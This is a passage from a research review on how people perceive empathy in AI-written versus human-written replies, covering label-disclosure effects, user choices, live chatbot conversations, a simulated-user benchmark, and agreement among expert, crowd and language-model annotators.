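Replies credited to a person scored 0.34 standard deviations higher for overall empathy, and 0.43 higher for positivity resonance, than similar replies credited to an AI. By the calculation used earlier for the pooled medical results, a gap of 0.34 means that a reply credited to a person has about a 60% chance of outscoring a similar one credited to an AI. Across the nine studies, participants also found the replies credited to a person more supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and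 models.

Zhao's December 2025 replication used Gemini 2.5 Flash and analysed data from 272 participants. The gap in overall empathy ratings was 0.47 standard deviations. The sample is too small to show that the effect has grown since the original study, but the effect clearly persists with a newer model.

Rubin and colleagues also found that some participants in the "human" group believed, without any prompting, that the other person had used AI to help write the reply. The more they believed it, the less empathy and support they saw. Zhao found a relationship in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

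### Understanding, feeling with and caring

Whether a message is credited to a person or an AI affects ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of Rubin's co-authors works, separates three kinds. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is concern for the person and readiness to help. In their third set of studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to write replies that each emphasised one of the three. Participants rated the cognitive replies almost the same whether they were credited to a person or an AI, but rated the affective and motivational replies higher when they thought a person had written them.

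Zhao used replies that combined understanding, shared feeling and care, and found a similar pattern, with significant gaps for shared feeling and care but not for understanding. The gap for understanding had a p-value of 0.078, so it is safer to conclude that ratings of understanding fell least than that they did not fall. Rubin and colleagues' first study did not find a difference between the three kinds of empathy, but their next one did.

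The pattern makes sense given what the sentences are about. "You trained him, and then he got the job you wanted" describes someone's trouble, and anyone can check it against the facts. "My heart aches for you" is a claim about the writer, so a reader who learns that the writer is a language model has a reason to doubt it that doesn't apply to the first sentence.

### How much the name matters beside the text

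In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers varied the stated author independently of the true one. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard and understood than the human replies did, but labelling a reply as AI-written lowered its ratings.

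When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, summarise that result: people felt equally heard by an AI they knew to be an AI and by a person they knew to be a person. If the effects of text and label simply add up, then

AI's lead with true labels = advantage of its text − cost of its label = 0

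and the label cost the AI about as much as its wording gained. On the medical forum replies, the wording had mattered three to four times as much as the name. The label therefore has no standard price that a researcher could subtract from a score.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured the change directly by having proxy raters compare pairs of replies on a five-point compassion scale. Only some of the raters saw who had written each reply. GPT-4 led human replies picked for their quality by 0.65 points when authors were hidden and by 0.27 when they were shown. Its lead over volunteers trained to answer a crisis line was 0.83 with authors hidden and 0.38 with authors shown. Disclosure therefore removed more than half of the AI's advantage in both experiments, but the AI stayed ahead even of the trained volunteers. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing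 interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 people who exchanged messages online and found that the AI created more closeness than human partners only when it was labelled as human.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) provides the main evidence against a strong label effect. The researchers selected 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had judged likely to be human-written, then presented advice from each source under both human and AI labels. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any of four ratings. In the second, with 500 participants and a more prominent label, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.31 points out of 5 and emotional empathy by 0.33. The effects on cognitive and motivational empathy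 were still not significant.

Festor and colleagues conclude that readers respond mainly to the language. That is fair for their material, in which GPT-4's text clearly led on three of the four ratings. But they required p < 0.01, a threshold that could miss a small effect, and in the first experiment the average rating was lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.22 points. This looks more like a small effect than none. It may be small because the advice addressed an invented friend facing a break-up, so participants could not learn from the label whether anybody cared about *them*. Nearly a third of the original participants also failed to recall their instructions, which suggests that many had barely noticed the label. The researchers excluded them, but some of those who remained may not have given it much thought either.

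### Choosing a human, then rating the AI higher

In daily life, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot, and they can decide not to. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) examined that decision in four studies. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a genuine reply from that source, and rated it on seven-point scales. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Later they received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the studies that used new material.

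| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead: empathy | AI's lead: feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants, each answering one person | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

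Wenger and colleagues found that in every study, people chose human replies more often but rated the AI's replies higher. They call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The preference for humans is consistent but modest, at 11 or 12 choices out of 20 in the first two studies. Between 11% and 26% of participants chose the AI most of the time. The preference looks stronger when people are asked directly. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed readers pairs of answers without saying who wrote them, and the readers tended to pick ChatGPT's as the more empathetic. Yet 77% of them in one survey and 85% in another wanted a human to answer any such question of their own. A task with 20 free choices probably understates the preference, because people get curious about the other deck. Curiosity and speed were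 among the main reasons people gave for choosing AI in Rubin and colleagues' studies. Many others chose to wait for a human, and some waited just to have a person read their story, even though they would get no reply, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

The choices and the ratings don't contradict each other, because participants chose a source before seeing the reply and rated the reply afterwards. Someone can prefer a card from a friend to a better-written one from a shop. Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people may accept less empathetic wording from someone who knows them well. The studies can't test that, since all the human writers were strangers.

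Participants rated only replies from the source they had picked, so the replies were not randomly assigned. If people in the fourth study kept their most painful situations for a human, the human writers had the harder job, and the AI's lead of 0.26 may partly reflect that. In studies 2 to 4, Wenger and colleagues separated judgements of the reply ("The response was empathetic") from the reader's own state ("Reading this response makes me feel cared for"), and the AI's lead was almost the same on both. This could mean that a more empathic reply comforts people more, or it could be a halo effect.

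Participants even thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Wenger told Penn State that it isn't clear whether they perceived effort or answered as though the AI were a person. Either way, they seem to have judged effort from the text, even though each reply was labelled as human or AI. The label still changed how much perceived effort counted towards empathy. In the second study, one extra point of perceived effort went with a full extra point of empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 of a point for the AI's.

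### Why the score does not belong to the text alone

In the experiments with Bing Chat and the medical forum replies, readers gave the same words different average empathy ratings depending on who they were told had written them. A rating therefore depends on at least the words and the reader's belief about their author. The effort result suggests that the two also interact, because readers give a person more credit than an AI for the same apparent effort.

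The stated author of a message doesn't affect behavioural coding if the coders never see who it is. If a researcher tells some raters that a nurse wrote a sentence and tells others that a chatbot wrote it, the two groups may rate it differently, but a blind coder's code for it stays the same. Suppose a company adds a notice to its chatbot that says "You are talking to an AI", and its average empathy rating drops by a third of a point. The company can't tell from the ratings alone whether the notice caused the drop or an update had changed how the chatbot writes. If blind coders find the same behaviours in the same proportions as before, the notice becomes the more likely cause.

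Neither this stability nor good agreement between coders makes a code valid. Blinding can also fail if coders recognise a chatbot's style and let their guess influence how they code doubtful cases. Empathy ratings are still useful for comparing texts that all carry the same label. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4 had a lead over human advice under each label, so the label can't explain that lead.

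### When the name is information

The label effect may reflect more than prejudice. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry, who also worked on Rubin's studies, proposes that genuine empathy from another person changes what we expect of them, in particular how close they will be to us and how committed in future. On this account, empathy that is low-effort, automated or outsourced changes these expectations less.

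An example with invented numbers shows why. A woman's father has died, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that a new neighbour would help her in a crisis. Suppose that 80% of neighbours who would help write a kind note after a death, and only 20% of those who wouldn't. If she gets a note, the chance that this neighbour would help becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

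or 63%. Now suppose that an app writes the notes and 80% of both groups send one. The chance after a note is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30, exactly what it was before. The wording could be the same in both cases, but only the first note tells her anything about the neighbour. If she finds the app's note less comforting, she has not misread it.

Perry's account fits two of Rubin and colleagues' findings. The label mattered most for shared feeling and care, the parts of empathy that would predict future help. A general dislike of AI should have lowered ratings for understanding just as much. Merely suspecting AI assistance also lowered people's ratings.

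The commitment explanation fits other findings less well. The supposed human in Rubin and colleagues' first study was an anonymous participant who could offer no future commitment, so their sympathy could not signal any. The explanation could still hold if people respond to a stranger's sympathy out of a habit formed with friends and relatives, but that is an extra assumption. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for human empathy may be part of a wider aversion to algorithms, since people also avoid AI advice on moral and personal questions. In the medical forum experiment, a physician's name also raised ratings for the quality of information, which has little to do with commitment, though a reader might reasonably trust a physician's facts more.

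Whether the label effect is an error therefore depends on the question the rater answers. In one item, Festor and colleagues ask whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". A reader who lowers that score after learning that the author is a language model is using relevant evidence. The same reader would have much less reason to lower a score for how accurately the message summarises the problem, since the message has not changed.

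### Blind and disclosed ratings

A blind rating, in which raters don't learn who wrote each reply, suits questions about wording. If a hospital wants to know whether its staff or a chatbot writes more empathic letters, it should hide who wrote each one. Otherwise, the ratings will also reflect the raters' opinions of chatbots.

Ratings made with the source disclosed suit questions about what people will experience when they know the source. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that ethical use of AI requires consent and transparency, so users of an honest service would normally know. A blind test would then overestimate AI's advantage. In their comparison with crisis responders, it would have predicted an advantage of 0.83 points, but readers who knew who wrote each response gave AI an advantage of 0.38.

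Disclosure may change which of two versions of the same chatbot users prefer, even though both would carry the same AI label. One version might write "I feel your pain" where the other describes the user's situation precisely. The AI label lowers ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding, so the first version could win a blind test but lose among users who know they are talking to an AI. It therefore makes sense to test both versions under the label that users will see.

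Neither kind of rating is enough when an employee sends an AI draft under their own name. Recipients will see a human author, but some will suspect that AI helped, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that they will feel less supported. An evaluation would have to include a group that knows about the assistance. To learn whether people will use a service at all, researchers need to offer them a real choice, because high ratings from those who tried it don't measure how many would rather have waited for a person.

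Blind raters also form beliefs about who wrote a reply. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, a group told nothing about the author rated the overall quality of GPT-4's advice at 4.08, close to the 4.13 it received under a human label and further from the 3.91 under an AI label. The differences are small, but they suggest that readers without a label mostly assumed a human author. In 2023, Howe and colleagues' readers couldn't pick out ChatGPT's answer even when they knew that one of the two came from a computer, with 54% and 49% guessing correctly. As people learn to recognise AI writing, or begin to suspect it everywhere, blind raters could give the same text lower scores. Researchers can check for this by asking blind raters, after scoring, who they think wrote each reply.

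## Ratings from people in live conversations with chatbots

Most of the ratings so far came from people who read a single reply. In a live conversation, the user can correct a misunderstanding, ask for something else or lose patience, and the chatbot has to handle that.

### Rating every reply

The dataset in *SENSE-7* contains 695 conversations that 109 employees of a large technology company had with chatbots over about four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be empathic, GPT-3.5 with an extra step for remembering details, or Llama 2, without telling them which. Participants brought their own concerns. About 44% of the conversations were information tasks, such as help with writing, while 30% dealt with personal issues and 26% with issues at work.

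After each conversation, participants rated every reply for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, from "very poor" (1) to "very good" (5). They could mark empathy as not applicable. They then rated the whole conversation on the same dimensions.

| Dimension | What the chatbot should show | A failure that a participant reported |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | It recognises the user's feelings | A user found seven productivity tips overwhelming and got another list |
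| Cognitive understanding | It grasps the user's perspective and goals | A user needed four rounds of feedback to get a detailed fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | It adapts, and knows when to advise | It pushed one solution while the user kept describing feelings about a boss |
| Prosocial expression | It shows concern and a wish to help | It told a user who was heartbroken over suing their sister that it couldn't help |
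| Interest | It shows curiosity and attention | It met an account of a conflict with a friend with five general solutions |
| Contextual understanding | It considers the user's circumstances | It gave generic suggestions to a user who described possible depression |
| Relational continuity | It recalls and uses earlier exchanges | It twice wrote five paragraphs for a user who wanted a short blurb |

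The dimensions describe behaviour, but the scores are still ratings. Participants considered empathy applicable to only 45.9% of the 6,997 turns. Proxy raters who have to score every reply can't mark the turns where empathy doesn't apply.

Ratings on the seven dimensions were closely correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 across the 2,324 turns where all seven applied. This looks like a halo effect, but the separate dimensions seem most informative when a reply is less successful. Of those turns, 12.7% had at least one rating of "poor" or "very poor", and only 2.4% had such ratings on all seven dimensions. In 8.4% of the turns, or about two-thirds of those with a poor rating, the user rated the reply as poor on one dimension and good on another.

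### The cost of a poor turn

Conversations with at least one poor turn scored 0.66 points lower out of 5 for overall empathy, after the researchers allowed for the chatbot, the topic and the participant's characteristics. This difference was larger than the empathic version of GPT-4's lead over the other three chatbots (0.35 to 0.47 points). Participants aged 26 to 55 were also less willing to use the chatbot again for the same task after a conversation with a poor turn, by 0.86 to 0.97 points.

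A poor turn may affect the rating of the whole conversation by more than its share. The average conversation had 10 turns, and users considered empathy applicable to about 4.6 of them. If one of those turns dropped from 4 to 2, the average would fall by 2 / 4.6 = 0.43 points, which is less than 0.66. But some conversations had several poor turns, which would also produce a larger drop. Participants had also just labelled each reply when they rated the whole conversation, which may have reminded them of the worst one. And someone who was irritated from the start could have given low ratings to both the replies and the conversation.

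Studies of single replies can easily miss occasional failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a poor reply one time in ten, at random. A rater who sees one reply has a 10% chance of seeing a poor one, but a user who receives ten replies has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one.

### What the transcript leaves out

*SENSE-7* also tested whether GPT-4o could infer users' ratings from the transcripts of 672 conversations. The researchers gave it definitions of the seven dimensions and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' own, so it could distinguish better conversations from worse ones to a modest degree. It matched the user's rating 48.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if it had always answered "very good" (47%). It came within one level 96% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "good" (97%), because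 users rated 652 of the 672 conversations neutral, good or very good.

Some of the information that GPT-4o needed was not in the transcript. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a kind but firm style of leadership, and got a reply about adopting a child. The same participant marked a reply as poor for not including videos, which they had never asked for. A human coder couldn't have known what the participant wanted either, but could record that the chatbot answered an ambiguous request without asking a clarifying question, which a developer can fix.

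Coders can also look for patterns across turns that might explain users' reactions. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, used trained models to label the tactics in 322 emotional-support conversations with chatbots, some of them from *SENSE-7*. Users tended to be less willing to engage again with chatbots that repeated their tactics more from one turn to the next (rank correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). For a correlation of that size, the p-value implies only about 70 observations, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

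### Chatbots that seemed less empathic than people

*SENSE-7* had no human partners for comparison. *The Illusion of Empathy: How AI Chatbots Shape Conversation Perception* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024; not the similarly titled paper by Cuadra and colleagues) analysed 59 text conversations between two people and 96 between a person and a chatbot. Crowd workers read a news article, wrote a short essay about it and then discussed it. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 in the 2023 data and GPT-4 in the 2024 data.

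Participants rated whether their partner "had genuine empathy" on a scale from 1 to 7, giving human partners an average of 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. Chatbots also scored lower on sharing the participant's emotions (1.62 against 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4) and, by a smaller margin, on seeing the participant's point of view (2.33 against 2.66). Participants felt about equally close to both kinds of partner.

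Liu and colleagues also report that chatbots received higher ratings for conversation quality, but the evidence for this is thinner. Only the 2024 participants rated quality, on a single five-point question, and the researchers used statistical models to compare chatbots and people at the same level of perceived empathy. In those models, chatbots led by at least 1.05 points, but in the model for general empathy the lead shrank by 0.18 with each extra point on the empathy scale. If 1.05 is the lead at an empathy score of zero, as is usual in such models, the lead would be about 0.3 points at a score of 4. Since human partners scored higher on empathy, the average conversation with a chatbot may have been no better than the average one with a person. The finding is best read as a sign that users tolerate low empathy more readily from a chatbot than from a person.

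### Why users and onlookers can disagree

The pooled results from proxy raters favoured AI, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that such raters preferred GPT-4 even to trained crisis-line volunteers. Studies of proxy raters and of people in live conversations differ in several ways besides who gave the ratings, so they don't establish that chatbots seem empathic only to onlookers. Comparing the medical forum study with an experiment by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, shows these differences.

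| | Medical forum study | Liu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a medical question | Discuss a news article | Talk about the user's own emotional experience |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Label | Hidden | "Bot:" before each message | Disclosed before the chat |
| Rater | Health professionals | The user | The user |
| Higher ratings | AI | Human | AI, but only among users who had chosen AI |

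Participants in Liu and colleagues' study discussed a news article, which gave their partners little reason to offer comfort. The prompt also told the chatbot to reply in at most two sentences, and to respond to a greeting by asking about the article, not the person's feelings. The team used text classifiers to score messages from 0 to 2 on each of the three EPITOME mechanisms. The chatbots' messages scored higher than people's on emotional reactions (0.52 against 0.32) but much lower on interpretations (0.07 against 0.31). The chatbots seem to have offered warmth without showing much understanding.

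The label probably contributed too, especially as the question asked about "genuine" empathy. The reported t-statistic implies a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations between human partners and chatbots. An AI label had about half that effect in Rubin and colleagues' first study (0.34) and Zhao's replication (0.47), so it could explain around half of the gap here. GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathic than the human partners (4.10 against 4.98), without being told which were which. This suggests that the wording of the responses mattered as well, but GPT-4o could identify the partners with 61% accuracy, so the test wasn't fully blind. Its scores also correlated only weakly with users' ratings of individual conversations (0.20 for human partners and 0.06 for chatbots).

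People still rated AI replies above human ones even when the replies addressed their own troubles, both in the experiments with Bing Chat and in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study. Those were single replies, however, and Wenger's participants only received replies from a source they had chosen.

Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner, whatever their preference, told them which it was, and had them chat for five minutes. The human partners were other participants, who had the same instructions to be supportive as the AI. In the final sample of 944, AI support got higher ratings than human support only among people who had preferred AI. This may explain why the AI did so well in Wenger and colleagues' study even when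 it was labelled as AI.

Participants' expectations may explain part of this. Before the conversations, they expected people to be more supportive than AI (by 0.43 standard deviations) but also more judgmental (by 0.71). A proxy rater is not the one being supported or judged. Talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

Ratings may exaggerate how much a "human" or "AI" label matters to the user's wellbeing. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people benefited from 25 minutes of emotional disclosure whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

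### Tracking a simulated user

In *SENSE-7*, users' unspoken expectations made their ratings hard to predict. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying the user's needs in advance. In this benchmark, an LLM plays the user according to a "persona card". One card describes Lin Xiaoyue, a 23-year-old who has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam and whose mock scores have stopped improving. She wants someone to affirm her decision, doesn't need study tips and can't stand slogans such as "Hard work always pays off". A judge model assesses the chatbot's replies, and a director model guides the simulated user and decides when to end the conversation.

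EMPA represents the user's state as a point in three dimensions. The cognitive coordinate represents the need to have the problem understood, the affective one the need to have feelings recognised and accepted, and the proactive one the need to regain motivation and the ability to act. All three are zero when the user has no unmet needs. The judge sets the starting point from the persona card. As an invented example, a user like Lin might start at P = (−6, −8, −24), which is √(6² + 8² + 24²) = 26 units from zero.

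During the conversation, the judge marks progress and setbacks on each axis. Modest progress earns 1 point and a major step 3. A setback costs 2 points, or 4 to 5 if it is severe. Together these marks form a vector v, which EMPA adds to the user's state. It also calculates how far the reply moved the user in the direction of greatest need:

effective work = v · (−P / |P|)

For this user, the direction towards zero is (6, 8, 24) / 26, or about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). A reply that gives her a new understanding of the problem gains 3 cognitive points, but only 3 × 0.23 = 0.69 units of effective work. A reply that restores her motivation scores 3 × 0.92 = 2.77. An empty slogan that loses 2 points on every axis scores −2.92. Two replies with equally large effects can therefore score very differently, depending on what the user needs.

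The outcome counts for 40% of the final score, efficiency for 20%, and how steadily the conversation moves in the right direction for 40%. Across 30 scenarios, most of them difficult, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 107.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 99.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro 97.6. GPT-4o, which many earlier empathy studies used, scored 33.7.

Zhang and colleagues call the models in the next group "safe stagnators" because they kept validating the user's feelings without moving the conversation forward. Seed 2.0, from this group, matched Gemini 3 on outcome (both about 104) but scored 60 for efficiency, compared with Gemini's 104. A rater who saw only one of Seed's replies might have found nothing wrong with it. The efficiency score treats faster progress as better, but a grieving person may want to stay with a feeling for a while.

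Two tests give the scoring method qualified support. In the first, the researchers kept 251 replies unchanged but altered the user's priorities. Scores dropped in 72.5% of cases, by 1.22 points on average, which wouldn't be expected if the scores measured only warm wording. But the median drop was only 0.17, and the researchers had selected replies with positive scores, so random variation in the judge's marks would have produced some decline anyway. In the second test, they replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's scores fell by 4.36 points on average, while a simpler score that ignored direction rose by 1.65. This result is partly due to the judge's instructions, which require penalties for showy but empty empathy.

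The main objection is that a language model plays the user. It follows a card that the designers wrote, and another model estimates its "state". Half of the test personas have a high threshold for empathy, which leads them to reject generic comfort, so the ranking partly reflects the designers' view of what people need. A chatbot could also do well by producing what the judge model scores as progress, whether or not a person would feel better.

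Zhang and colleagues tried human ratings in a pilot, where annotators read a persona card and judged the replies as that person. The annotators disagreed substantially, especially over unfamiliar personas such as elite climbers, and the team decided not to use their ratings as ground truth. That is reasonable, because someone playing a part is also a proxy rater, but it means nobody has checked EMPA's scores against the experience of people who have these problems. Researchers can still use the simulation to present every chatbot with the same user, and to change that user's needs while keeping the reply fixed. It is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses, such as endless validation, than to predicting how comforted real users will feel.

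### Coding what the user does next

Researchers can also study the course of a conversation by coding the user's side of it. In *Health Inquiry with AI*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 participants in mainland China. The participants read scenarios about general health, sensitive topics and mental health, and asked a chatbot about them as if they were the person described. Each participant used all four versions of the chatbot, which expressed empathy in words, through visual cues, in both ways or in neither.

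The researchers coded what participants wrote after the chatbot's first reply, using four "communicative acts":

- asking a question
- expressing a concern, such as fear or frustration
- making an assertive response, such as stating a preference or disagreeing
- giving unprompted context that was not in the scenario and that the chatbot had not asked for

These acts matter in medicine because they give clinicians the information they need to tailor advice. They are also easy to recognise. After working through a third of the data together to settle their differences, two coders independently coded another third and reached a kappa of 0.94.

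Empathic wording made participants' messages five to six Chinese characters longer on average, but it had no significant effect on any of the four acts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that participants may have written more to be polite or to reciprocate. The health topic had a much clearer effect. Participants asked more questions about sensitive conditions, and they expressed more concerns and volunteered more context when the topic was mental health.

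The study was too small to rule out an effect of empathic wording. The estimated difference in question-asking was 0.96 for verbal empathy and 1.10 for verbal and visual empathy combined. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for the kind of model the team used, the odds of asking a question were 2.6 and 3.0 times as high as without empathy. Those would be large effects, but the estimates were so imprecise (p = 0.54 and 0.49) that they are also compatible with no effect. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people with real symptoms have more to disclose and more reason to hold back.

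According to the researchers' manipulation check, participants noticed the chatbot's empathy, but it didn't detectably change what they asked or disclosed. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), by contrast, an LLM annotator found significant differences in expressed empathy between three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, but ordinary users may have struggled to tell the versions apart.

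Unlike ratings, codes for users' actions don't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, but they still need interpretation. A second question may mean that the user feels safe enough to ask more, or that the first answer was unclear. To tell these apart, a coder has to read the chatbot's reply and the user's response together.

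## How well experts, crowd workers and language models agree on empathic behaviour

The two coders in the Chinese health study reached a kappa of 0.94, but they were recording simple acts such as asking a question. Judging whether a message validates someone's feelings or shows that the writer has understood them is harder. If experts can't agree on that, their codes are little better than ratings, and there is no consistent human judgement for a language model to reproduce.

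In a 2025 comparison of frameworks, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested how well experts, crowd workers and language models agree on empathic behaviour. They drew 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which someone shares a problem and another person tries to help. According to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, the problems ranged from awkward social incidents and money worries to self-harm and discrimination.

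Each of the four datasets comes with a framework, a set of questions that annotators answer on a numerical scale, and there are 21 questions in total. Three experts and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each answered every question for the 50 conversations it applied to. The team used existing crowd worker scores for the three older datasets and recruited 150 people online to annotate the fourth. The experts all co-wrote the paper. Two are senior communication professors, and the third is a junior researcher who trained with one of them.

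### The four frameworks

| Framework | Conversations | Scale | Questions | Mean kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between crowd workers about an emotional experience | 1 to 5 | 3 | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post about mental health and one reply | 0 to 2 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal situation and one written reply | 1 to 7 | 9 | 0.60 |
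| Lend an Ear | Chats with an AI playing someone with trouble at work | 1 to 5 | 6 | 0.55 |

Since each framework has its own conversations, a gap between two frameworks may come from the conversations as well as the questions.

Only one of the three questions in Empathetic Dialogues is about empathy. It asks whether the responses showed an understanding of the other person's feelings, while the other two ask whether they were relevant and easy to understand. Perceived Empathy comes from Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment with Bing Chat, though Kumar and colleagues used only the human-written replies. Six of the nine questions in Perceived Empathy ask how a reply would make the recipient feel, and the other three cover its emotional support, its practical support and the writer's effort.

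The team itself created Lend an Ear. Three of its questions cover things a supporter should do: validate emotions, encourage the other person to say more, and show understanding by paraphrasing. The other three cover things to avoid: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions.

EPITOME is the closest of the four to a codebook. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) defines a weak form of each mechanism, which scores 1, and a strong form, which scores 2. Its examples are all replies to someone who wrote, "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

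| Mechanism | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The strong form is always the more specific one. A reply that offers only advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

### How close the model came to the experts

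Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Across the 21 questions, the median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowd workers, but its results for the separate questions have a median of 0.33.)

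Gemini's figure doesn't mean that it outdid the experts. The 0.58 compares one expert with another, while the 0.60 compares Gemini with the median of all three experts, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose each expert's score is a shared judgement plus independent error, and that any two experts correlate at 0.58. A fourth, equally good expert should then correlate with the average of the first three at

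0.58 / √(0.58 + 0.42 / 3) = 0.68

Weighted kappa is usually close to the correlation when both sets of scores have a similar average and spread, so Gemini was probably somewhat less reliable than a fourth expert would have been. The crowd workers had the same advantage but reached only 0.33.

Gemini also had more guidance than the human annotators. Its prompt included the team's own principles of empathic communication, such as validating feelings before trying to solve the problem, and three example conversations that experts had scored. The result shows that a model can apply these experts' approach, but experts from another tradition might agree with the model less.

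The model generally did well on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, expert–expert agreement had a correlation of 0.67 with expert–model agreement, but only 0.17 with expert–crowd agreement. Co-author Matthew Groh said in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is".

The one clear exception was whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where the experts' median kappa was 0.49 but Gemini's agreement with them was only 0.17. In a supplementary comparison of three models with two kinds of prompt, no combination scored above 0.14. Dismissal is perhaps the behaviour that developers of support chatbots would most want to catch, so a good average across a framework is not enough reason to trust a model on every code.

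The separate kappas are also imprecise because each comes from 50 conversations. By the usual approximation for a correlation, a value of 0.58 has a margin of error of almost 0.2. The paper also gives two different figures for Gemini's agreement with the experts on unsolicited advice, 0.66 in the main results and 0.47 in the supplement.

Many evaluations of LLM annotators report an F1 score instead of kappa. F1 treats the experts' labels as the truth and combines the share of the annotator's labels that are right with the share of true cases the annotator finds. Kumar and colleagues show that F1 can be misleading for empathy. Individual experts averaged an F1 of 63.9 on EPITOME and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, even though Perceived Empathy was the more reliable of the two by kappa. The F1 scores differ largely because EPITOME has three possible answers and Perceived Empathy has seven, and F1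 counts a 5 in place of a 6 as wrong.

### Why crowd workers gave higher scores

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissing emotions because it turns one person's trouble into something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others saw validation, encouragement to say more and a demonstration of understanding. At least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, but no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

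Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained readers give credit for good intentions. That is plausible for Lend an Ear, but the evidence from EPITOME is less clear. Crowd workers found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, and experts found them in 20%. In one reply to a lonely person, the crowd worker based a strong score on the words "I reconnected with an old friend", which the experts did not accept as showing understanding. But Sharma and colleagues' original definition counts a description of a similar experience as a strong interpretation, so the crowd worker may have been following that rule.

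Those crowd workers had more training than the name suggests. Sharma and colleagues hired eight freelancers, trained them by phone for 30 minutes to an hour in total, and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Pairs of them then agreed with an average kappa of 0.69. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowd workers doesn't close the gap with experts. For EPITOME, a safer conclusion is that two groups with different training gave different answers.

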